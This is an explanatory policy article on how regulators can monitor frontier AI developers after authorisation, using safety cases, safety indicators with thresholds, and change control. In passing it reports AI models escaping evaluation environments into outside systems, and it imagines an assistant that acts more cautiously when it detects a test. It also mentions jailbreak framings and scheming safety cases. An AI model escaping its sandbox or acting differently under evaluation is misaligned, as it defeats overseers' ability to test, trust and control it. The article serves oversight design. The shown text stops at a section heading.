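# How regulators can oversee AI developers after authorisation without micromanaging them

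## Why approval is not the end of oversight

Oversight after authorisation begins once a government has allowed a company to do something risky. Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear plants have practised it for decades, but for artificial intelligence (AI) it is still mostly a plan. There is no general licensing regime with a long record of overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The difficulty for a regulator is to monitor such a company after approving it, and to intervene when necessary, without starting to run it.

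An *authorisation* is official permission to develop, use or release a system, on stated conditions. For example, a regulator might allow an invented company, Developer A, to sell banks an assistant that writes software, on condition that the assistant never connects to the internet. The regulator would normally base its decision on a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developer A might argue that its assistant cannot attack outside computers because it has no connection to them, and attach records of several hundred failed attempts to make it connect. The argument holds only within the system's *operating limits*, which are the uses, users, tools and safeguards that the argument assumes and the authorisation covers.

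*Monitoring* means repeatedly checking, while the system is in use, whether the claims in its safety case still hold. Developer A might do this without any official involved, by counting each week how often the assistant tried to open an outside connection. *Supervision* is oversight by officials who can obtain non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. It grew out of banking. As Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level, look at new products before they reach the market and require changes when a pattern worries them. A supervisor of Developer A might read the weekly counts, ask an engineer about a sudden rise, and decide that a written explanation is enough.

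*Micromanagement* means making operating decisions for a developer when requiring a result or an explanation would have been enough. For example, a regulator can require Developer A to investigate every attempted connection within a day as part of ordinary supervision, but it would be micromanaging if it chose which engineer should investigate and with which software.

### How an approval goes out of date

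Regulators need to keep watching a product after approval even if it stays the same. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system of "approval regulation", in which a firm has to test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. A drug on sale ten years after approval is the same molecule the firm tested. Yet the FDA and its European counterpart still inspect factories, order further trials, collect reports of adverse events, revise warnings and sometimes take a drug off the market. Over those ten years, what people know about the drug changes. With an AI system, the product itself changes too.

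The clearest reason to continue oversight after approval is that developers release new versions of their models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), evaluates it and deploys it. The test results describe the model people are using only until the weights are next updated, and then the model has to be tested again. Companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so outsiders cannot easily tell when the results are out of date. A regulator that relied on public information might keep citing results for a model that nobody uses any more.

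A frozen model can also end up inside a different system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers now connect frontier models to software tools and whole computer environments, rather than using them only to produce text or images. If Developer A adds a web browser to its assistant, the model's weights stay the same, but the central claim of the safety case becomes false. New customers can have a similar effect, because a small firm may run the assistant's code without reviewing any of it, whereas the banks in the illustration may review every line first.

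An approval can fail even when the developer changes nothing, because somebody finds a way round a safeguard. A user might discover that the assistant will write malicious code if the request looks like a school exercise. The safety case already had this hole on the day of approval, but nobody knew about it. Carpenter and Ezell's comparison with medicines gives some reason to expect more such surprises from AI than from drugs. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. For liver damage, which is Carpenter and Ezell's example, regulators have established measurements and statistics, and trials usually involve enough patients for the harm to show. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell think the uncertainty is so deep that nobody can put sensible probabilities on the possible harms, and a test can only cover the dangers that somebody thought of.

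An approval that covers only public release also leaves out what happens before it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A model can therefore do consequential work, some of it on later models, before any customer has seen it. Testing carries risks too. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A regulator whose powers covered only release and customers' use would have had no authority over any of this. One advantage of supervision, according to Wills,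 is that officials could learn about capabilities a developer has not yet made public and see how it uses its own AI tools.

A model could also change by learning during deployment, though this is still largely hypothetical. In what researchers call continual learning, a model's weights change while it serves users. The Oxford Martin piece describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from every suggestion its users accept or reject. It picks up attack methods from security researchers that it lacked when evaluators examined it. Because users who object to its refusals mostly have good reasons, it gradually refuses less. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. The test report no longer describes the assistant accurately, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to update it.

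Refusals are exposed to this kind of erosion because training stores them in the same weights as everything else the model can do. Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests. All of this is a thought experiment, and in January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. A regulator could prepare for it by requiring a new evaluation whenever a model has changed by a set amount since it was tested, though nobody has fully worked out how to measure that change.

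### Two ways for a regulator to fail

Wills warns that AI regulation may fail to reduce the risks or may stifle innovation for no good reason. After an approval, each problem has a typical cause.

A regulator fails to reduce risk when it knows too little to act. If officials see only what the developer chooses to publish, they can miss all the changes described above. More documentation does not necessarily help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter thezvi, finds the companies' risk reports enlightening and often embarrassing for the companies, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. The reports are good as long as their writers keep to the spirit of the exercise, and when they do not, an outsider can at best notice. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy California law and keeps another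 as its own policy. An official would want to ask the engineers which one they follow, although having two frameworks does not prove that the legal one is misleading.

Oversight becomes stifling, by contrast, when a regulator takes over decisions it cannot make well. Wills concedes that industry has far more technical expertise than government and pays much better. An official who picks Developer A's training method, or the exact setting of one of its filters, knows less about the choice than the engineers do. If it turns out badly, Developer A can say it only followed instructions. Wills adds some less dramatic problems: firms that are unsure how to comply, decisions that look arbitrary, and a mandate that spreads until officials lose sight of the gravest risks.

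It is hard to guard against one of these failures without inviting the other, because officials need access to internal papers and staff to understand a developer, and that access also lets them meddle. Wills would separate learning about developers from intervening in their work. The legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would at first mostly gather information and spread good safety practice from one developer to another. They would delay a deployment, demand modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence only if serious risks came to light. The case for this design rests on analogy with aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where industry also knows more than the state and supervision is well established. But products in those fields change more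 slowly than frontier models do, so a developer may replace a model while the regulator is still learning about it.

### What exists in December 2026

Governments have so far built very little that could be called authorisation. Some US officials had talked of an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), but the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework instead (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Section 3(c) bars the use of anything in the scheme as authority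 for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The 30 days were a compromise. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90, and technology companies had pressed for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The public does not know what happens during those days. In early August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports.

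On September 29, 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It is a set of promises about how the companies will manage themselves. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording of its four layers of control:

- Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into technical systems.
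- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs what is wrong.
- An external auditor or evaluator, working with the company, assesses the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The reports go to the board rather than to an official with power to act on them. Business Standard notes that the accord includes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, while Dario Amodei, who signed it as Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start". Nobody can yet say how well the four layers perform, because the first deadlines are still ahead. CNA's *US administration officials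 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on December 3 to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

State laws are binding, but they require disclosure rather than approval. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, reports that California and New York law already requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* identifies the measures as SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York, and groups SB 315 in Illinois with them as a transparency bill. A developer that has published the required documents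 does not need an official's consent to go ahead.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages, comes closer to requiring approval. Companies must assess high-risk systems against standards before deploying them. Carpenter and Ezell consider this a control on market entry but not approval regulation, which in their view requires a regulator to decide case by case, based on mandatory tests. For the most powerful models, the Act requires safety testing and incident reporting but does not require companies to obtain permission.

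| Regime | What developers do | Legal force | Is it an authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2, 2026 | Offer the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary | No; the order excludes mandatory licensing |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Set up four layers of internal and external control | None; "morally binding" | No; a promise |
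| California SB 53, New York RAISE (Illinois SB 315 is of the same type) | Publish safety frameworks and system cards | State law in California and New York | No; a disclosure duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assess conformity with standards before deployment | Binding | In part; a condition of entry |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Test for safety and report incidents | Binding | No; duties of testing and disclosure |

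A government can intervene even without a licensing regime. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, as CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts.

### Amodei's proposal for legislation

On November 30, 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published an outline of a law that would go well beyond promises and disclosure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry has to slow down enough to proceed safely. The law would apply only to frontier companies. Its five elements, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set them out, are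 these:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
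3. Every frontier company admits independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model may not help to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency can extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and can stop the training or deployment of a model that passes one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no figures.

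Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Unlike everything in the table, the plan covers training and internal use, where several of the incidents described earlier arose, and combines mandatory tests with a power to block, which amounts to approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense.

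Such a law would cover few companies if it followed the framework Anthropic put forward in June. According to The Decoder, that framework would apply to companies that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either take in $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic has begun to act on parts of the plan on its own. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is testing a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

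Some of Trump's circle had objected to much milder measures before Amodei's plan appeared. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, warned him that even the voluntary June order would slow innovation, according to Geo News, and wrote in May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". When Trump withdrew a first version of that order, he said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

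Carpenter and Ezell raise a more technical doubt. Approval works for drugs partly because everyone can tell what the product is and which firm is responsible for it. A frontier AI product is hard to define, and many actors help develop and use it. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation to remove some of these obstacles, and they do not rule out approval.

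More objections come from the other side. Common Dreams (2026) collects several. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that surpasses human abilities, and do not accept slowing down as a substitute. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it, because the only federal bill the company has backed contained none of these measures. His doubt is a reason to watch Anthropic's lobbying, but it does not affect the merits of the five elements. Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing and auditing in principle but asks what would make them effective, since the large developers already test their models before release. The power to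 block is part of an answer, if officials have the evidence and the courage to use it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Companies, they say, would carry on as dangerously as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". They call this a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. Their argument applies to any authorisation based on tests, including Amodei's. Continued oversight after approval only partly answers it, because officials can correct a wrong judgement only if the warning signs appear before the damage does.

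## Turning a safety case into conditions that can be monitored

A developer writes a safety case to win approval. To check later whether the system is still safe, a regulator needs a list of what to measure and which results would be cause for concern. Much of the material for that list is already in the safety case, which, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which the argument is valid.

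In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that auditors should keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that the system should lose its certification immediately if new evidence invalidates the case. They would also approve a system only for a fixed period, after which the developer has to make its case again. Immediate withdrawal is workable only if the regulator and the developer have agreed beforehand what evidence would invalidate which claim, because otherwise they will have to argue about it during an incident.

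### From a claim to a measurement

Suppose a regulator has approved Developer A's coding assistant for banks based on three claims: the assistant has no internet connection, a misuse filter stops at least 99% of a defined class of attempts to get malicious code out of it, and the banks' programmers read its code before running it. To turn these claims into a monitoring plan, the regulator and Developer A first list them. For each claim, they then identify the assumptions behind it, set operating limits, choose a safety indicator with a threshold, name an owner, and write down what evidence would defeat the claim.

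The claims in a safety case need to be precise, because nobody can monitor a vague one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers could find no definition of severe harm, so they wrote their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind may have meant the document only as research, but if an authorisation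 had been based on it, an official could not have decided whether giving the model to the Gmail team broke the terms.

Each claim rests on assumptions, and these usually go out of date first. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked through a case close to Developer A's, for an imaginary assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their claim that tests do not overstate the safeguards depends on four things:

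- The test requests resemble what a real misuser would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in service.
- The red team, the people paid to break the safeguards, is more competent than the novices it stands in for.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.

The evidence for the first of these is expert judgement formed on a particular date. Developer A's 99% claim rests on the same assumption, and a new trick, such as presenting the request as a school exercise, can falsify it overnight.

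Where Developer A controls an assumption, the regulator can turn it into an operating limit. The assistant may serve only banks with a written procedure for reviewing code, it must not have browser or network tools, and the filter must screen every request. Developer A cannot control what attackers will try next, so somebody has to measure it.

A *safety indicator* is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The idea comes from automated vehicles, where UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires "safety performance indicators". *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as malicious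 code traced to the assistant. Leading indicators are meant to change before harm occurs, as the number of unexpected fail-safe activations might. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, because the first harm they record may be a disaster.

Choosing the threshold is harder than choosing the quantity. In the misuse example, Clymer and colleagues derive it from an estimate of harm. In simplified form, the yearly risk is

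R = a × D × P

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The assistant's contribution, or uplift, is R with the assistant minus R without it. Safeguards lower P by wasting the attacker's time, which is why the red team records how many hours each evasion took. For instance, with ten attempts a year, damage of $1 billion each and a success rate of 1 in 1,000 without the assistant, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If society will tolerate an uplift of $5 million, the success rate with the assistant must stay below 1.5 in 1,000, and the developer can work back from there to how good the filter has to be. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Even so, it lets an official ask why the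 figure is 99% and not 95%, and get an answer that somebody can dispute.

The right threshold for a control may also depend on how dangerous the model is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend pairing a measure of danger with a measure of control, so that the control must meet a stricter threshold once the danger passes a set level. Developer A might have to raise its filter from 99% to 99.5% if the assistant starts solving more than 30% of a set of hacking exercises.

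Each indicator also needs a named person who is responsible for noticing the reading and has the authority to act on it. Ratiu and colleagues want clear responsibilities in the operations, safety and development teams. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve frontier developers against 65 criteria, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Many frameworks also left unclear who makes the final decision on a step such as pausing development. The scores measure only written commitments, and companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

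Finally, the plan should state what would defeat each claim. Barrett and colleagues found no such statement in DeepMind's case, and thought it especially necessary because developers work to improve some of the very abilities whose absence the case relied on. A model that understands its own situation better is a better product. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal that treats authorisation as a continuing state, lists four grounds for suspending or revoking one: a material incident, evidence that proves inaccurate or incomplete, a change that takes the system beyond its approved scope, and a new threshold from the regulator. Those are a reasonable default, but each claim needs its own entry as well. Developer A's plan might look like this:

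| Claim | Assumption underneath | Operating limit | Safety indicator and threshold | Owner | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no outside connection | Banks install it with the network settings that Developer A tested | No browser or network tools | Successful outside connections: 1 or more | Head of infrastructure | A single successful connection |
| The filter stops at least 99% of the defined attempts | Test attempts resemble real ones | The filter screens every request | Misses in 500 fresh attempts a week: 11 or more | Head of safeguards | A sustained miss rate above 1%, or a reliable trick that the tests left out |
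| Programmers read the code before running it | They have time to read it | Only banks with a written review procedure | Share of code approved in under a minute: above 5% | Head of customer safety | A bank routinely runs code that nobody has read |

### Dynamic safety cases

A small team can keep three rows up to date by hand. A full safety case may have hundreds of claims, many of which depend on one another, so a change in one measurement can undermine several at once. To address this, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a *dynamic safety case* for frontier AI in December 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as using "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators to link the claims to live measurements and the state of the system. A management system then helps people revise the safety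 case as those change. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this semi-automated process on a safety case about cyber capabilities. After a bad week of filter tests at Developer A, such software might mark the 99% claim as doubtful, along with every broader claim that relied on it.

In aviation, Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) ties safety measurements to the core parts of a safety case, mainly the system's safety architecture and the risk model behind it. Engineers in several fields have since built on the idea. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), the designers of an autonomous system mark in advance the claims they expect to have to support again. Those claims reopen when an alert persists or somebody updates the software, each with an estimate of the cost of supporting it again. *Operationalizing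 Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the system's training data. The review uses the term "continuous recertification" for arrangements in which operational monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation.

The nearest relative of a frontier AI application is a tool for checking AI agents that look for security flaws in software. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) starts from an awkward fact about such agents, which is that a provider can swap the underlying model without changing its name. The tool therefore recalculates how far to trust the agent whenever the evidence, the model or the policy changes, and a software release can wait for the new result. A regulator could borrow this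 directly by making every test result in a safety case expire when the model behind it changes. (Which changes should also need the regulator's consent is the subject of the next section.)

All of these are research frameworks or prototypes, none from a regulator supervising a frontier developer. They show that software can keep measurements and claims connected, but it is not yet known whether officials would make better decisions with it. They also leave a statistical problem unsolved. According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how confident anyone should be about its real failure rate. For many AI safeguards, that confidence is most of what an official needs to know.

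### Five hundred attempts a week

Each week, testers make 500 fresh attempts of the approved class against Developer A's filter and count the misses, meaning the attempts that get through. If the filter stops exactly 99%, they should expect 5 misses (500 × 0.01). By chance, there will be 3 in some weeks and 8 in others, so the regulator sets the alarm at 11 misses.

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each count, provided the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. With a filter that is working exactly as approved, 11 or more misses occur in 1.3% of weeks. That sounds rare until one multiplies it out. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0132)^52, which is about 50%. If the filter falls to 97%, the expected number of misses rises to 15, and the alarm goes off in 88.5% of weeks. Moving the alarm up or down improves one of these figures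 at the expense of the other:

| Alarm at | False alarm in a given week (filter at 99%) | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a fall to 98% in a given week | Catches a fall to 97% in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 misses | 13% | Over 99% | 78% | 98% |
| 11 misses | 1.3% | 50% | 42% | 88.5% |
| 14 misses | 0.06% | 3% | 13% | 64% |

The 98% column matters because a filter at 98% lets through twice as many attempts as one at 99%. An alarm set at 11 misses the drop to 98% in most weeks. Over four weeks it has an 88% chance of going off at least once, so it usually detects a slow decline, but not quickly.

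What an official should conclude from an alarm depends on how likely a real fall was to begin with. If there is a 1% probability in any given week that the filter has dropped to 97%, the alarm will go off because of a real fall in 0.9% of weeks (0.01 × 0.885) and by chance in 1.3% (0.99 × 0.0132), so only about 40% of alarms will be real. An official who suspended the assistant at every alarm would be wrong more often than right, and Developer A would soon have a strong incentive to choose easier test attempts.

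A second batch of 500, which Developer A might run the next day, settles most of the doubt. If it also produces 11 or more misses, the probability of a real fall rises from 40% to about 98%. If it produces fewer, the probability drops to about 7%. So after an alarm, the regulator should ask what got through, whether it happens again and whether anything has changed before issuing an order. The no-connection claim is different because one confirmed success disproves it, whatever further sampling shows.

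These figures make the method look more reliable than it is, because they assume that test attempts are independent. They seldom are, since testers tend to write a few tricks and then vary the wording. Suppose the 500 attempts are really 50 tricks in ten versions each, and a trick either works in all ten or in none. The average is still 5 misses, but misses now come in groups of ten, so an alarm goes off if just two tricks happen to work. False alarms then occur in about 9% of weeks. A regulator that wants the 1.3% rate has to specify how testers choose their attempts as well as how many they make.

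Weekly tests also have to be fast enough for the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to fix a weakening safeguard, and they test this deadline by simulating novices who begin their attempts to cause harm at different times. A universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on any question, then suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example's parameters, the attempts are slow enough that risk takes three months to pass the limit, so one month is soon enough. Clymer and colleagues admit that the month is arbitrary and that the method does not yet handle harms that unfold in days. Malicious code is much closer to that kind of harm, since somebody can run it the same day the assistant writes it. Developer A's condition would probably have to combine the weekly test with automatic blocking that acts within minutes.

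Thresholds can also be too cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The 8-miss threshold would produce seven false alarms a year on average, and engineers who have cleared that many are unlikely to respond quickly to the next alarm.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

All of this assumes that the safety case was worth monitoring. The standard warning is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

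The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of Haddon-Cave's review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave judged it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his conclusion that, with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have been lost.

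An indicator such as the number of fuel leaks might have helped if somebody had connected leaks with the hot pipe. But the safety case was supposed to make that connection and did not, so a monitoring plan based on it would have had the same gap. The plan might even have made things worse, because its numbers would have added to the reassurance people took from 30 years of safe flying. Developer A faces the same temptation to feel reassured. After a year of four or five misses a week, few people will want to ask whether the 500 attempts still resemble what attackers do.

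Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea for AI. Outside experts would write a risk case with as much expert effort behind it as the developer's safety case, and the regulator would decide after hearing both. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that the ministry did accept 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The objection casts more doubt on the idea's history than on its usefulness. Barrett and colleagues found some of the most serious problems with DeepMind's system by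 trying to show that it was unsafe to deploy.

One of those problems affects what to monitor. DeepMind had argued that an AI under normal oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. Barrett and colleagues countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers even though nobody had hidden anything. A regulator that accepted DeepMind's theory would have chosen stealth as its safety indicator, and that indicator would have stayed low during a disaster of this kind. The reviewers also thought that DeepMind's tests gave only weak evidence that the model lacked stealth in real use, outside the test tasks.

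Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise the frontier AI work more broadly, including both of the Clymer papers. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of design, with flight tests as only one part of the evidence. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because nobody has found it doing anything seriously harmful. Feakins, Habli and Morgan see a risk of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. Some conditions in a monitoring plan should therefore cover the developer's work as well as the model's behaviour. For example, Developer A could report how many of the hazards it logged during training were still open at release.

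Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into hard standards, as Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. A threshold of 11 misses in 500 closely resembles a hard standard, but it is tied to a claim, and both can change together when Developer A has a better argument or a better test. The objection holds if the threshold stays in the authorisation after everyone has forgotten what it was for.

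Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that developers should just gather evidence and that writing safety cases is bad for their thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports safety cases, but wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build full ones for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, because too many research questions were open. The models of 2026 are significantly more advanced, so a regulator may have to authorise some systems on partial arguments. It should then record the missing parts as open questions with dates attached.

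### Failures that nobody put on the list

Even a careful safety case will miss something. A safety indicator can disprove a claim but not confirm it, and Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim may be false while its indicator looks normal. Their partial remedy is to add indicators that show when the original set is incomplete. If an accident happens while every lower-level reading is normal, or a broad claim fails and none of the narrow claims beneath it did, the safety team must add to the set. This is a good way to learn from unexpected failures, but it works only after one has happened. That may be acceptable for harms that a society can survive and learn from, such as a few fraudulent bank transfers.

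The alternative is to search for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the twelve developers had committed to doing this, for example through red teams with no fixed list of dangers, and most scored near zero. A regulator could make such a search a separate condition. Developer A's plan might reserve a tenth of the red team's hours for attempts outside the approved class, with no target and a duty to report anything new. The school-exercise trick would more likely turn up in those hours than among the 500.

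The British offshore oil and gas industry has dealt with this problem for longer than the AI industry has. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended a safety case for every installation, and regulations followed in 1992. At first, operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. Since 2005 an accepted safety case has lasted for the life of the installation, but the operator must keep it current. The operator must also review it thoroughly at least every five years, and whenever the regulator requires, and send the regulator a summary of each review.

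A thorough review reopens the argument itself, which no indicator can do. The operator asks whether the safety case would still convince somebody who knew what the industry knows today. Small modifications may have added up, equipment may have aged in ways the designers did not expect, and an accident on another platform may have revealed a danger that nobody had written down. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Cullen's later remark that safety cases in general were "intended to be an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Periodic review is meant to make operators think about risk again after approval has made that feel unnecessary.

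British waters have not seen another platform disaster on that scale. The safety case is at most part of the reason, since the government also moved offshore safety from its energy department to a separate regulator after Piper Alpha. An oil platform is also much easier to review than a frontier model, because it stays in one place for decades and engineers understand how steel and gas behave. Five years would be far too long between reviews for a product that its developer may replace several times a year. For Developer A, a review with each new main model, and at least once a year, would be a more sensible starting point, though no regime has tried it.

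The work is considerable but not prohibitive. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that a safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and that people still do most of the reviewing by hand. It proposes that language models do part of this reviewing, with a human checking them. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single round of review, with very limited help from DeepMind. At that rate, reviewing four main models a year from each of ten developers would take about 13 full-time reviewers, not counting any follow-up questions to developers.

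## Deciding which changes need the regulator's consent

Developer A will change its coding assistant many times while its authorisation lasts, and somebody has to decide whether each change needs the regulator's consent, advance notice, or only an entry in a log that officials may read later. This decision probably affects how intrusive oversight becomes more than anything else in an authorisation. A regulator that requires consent for every change will micromanage the developer, approving even the wording of error messages. If it relies on the log alone, it may find out about a new web browser months after the assistant started using it.

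Requiring consent makes sense for a *material change*, meaning one large enough to cast doubt on the approved safety case. It is hard to decide who should judge whether a change is material, because the developer understands the change best but also has the most to gain from calling it minor. The rules for American nuclear plants, American medical devices and AI systems in the European Union all have the company make the first judgement, but they deal with this problem differently.

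### Nuclear plants

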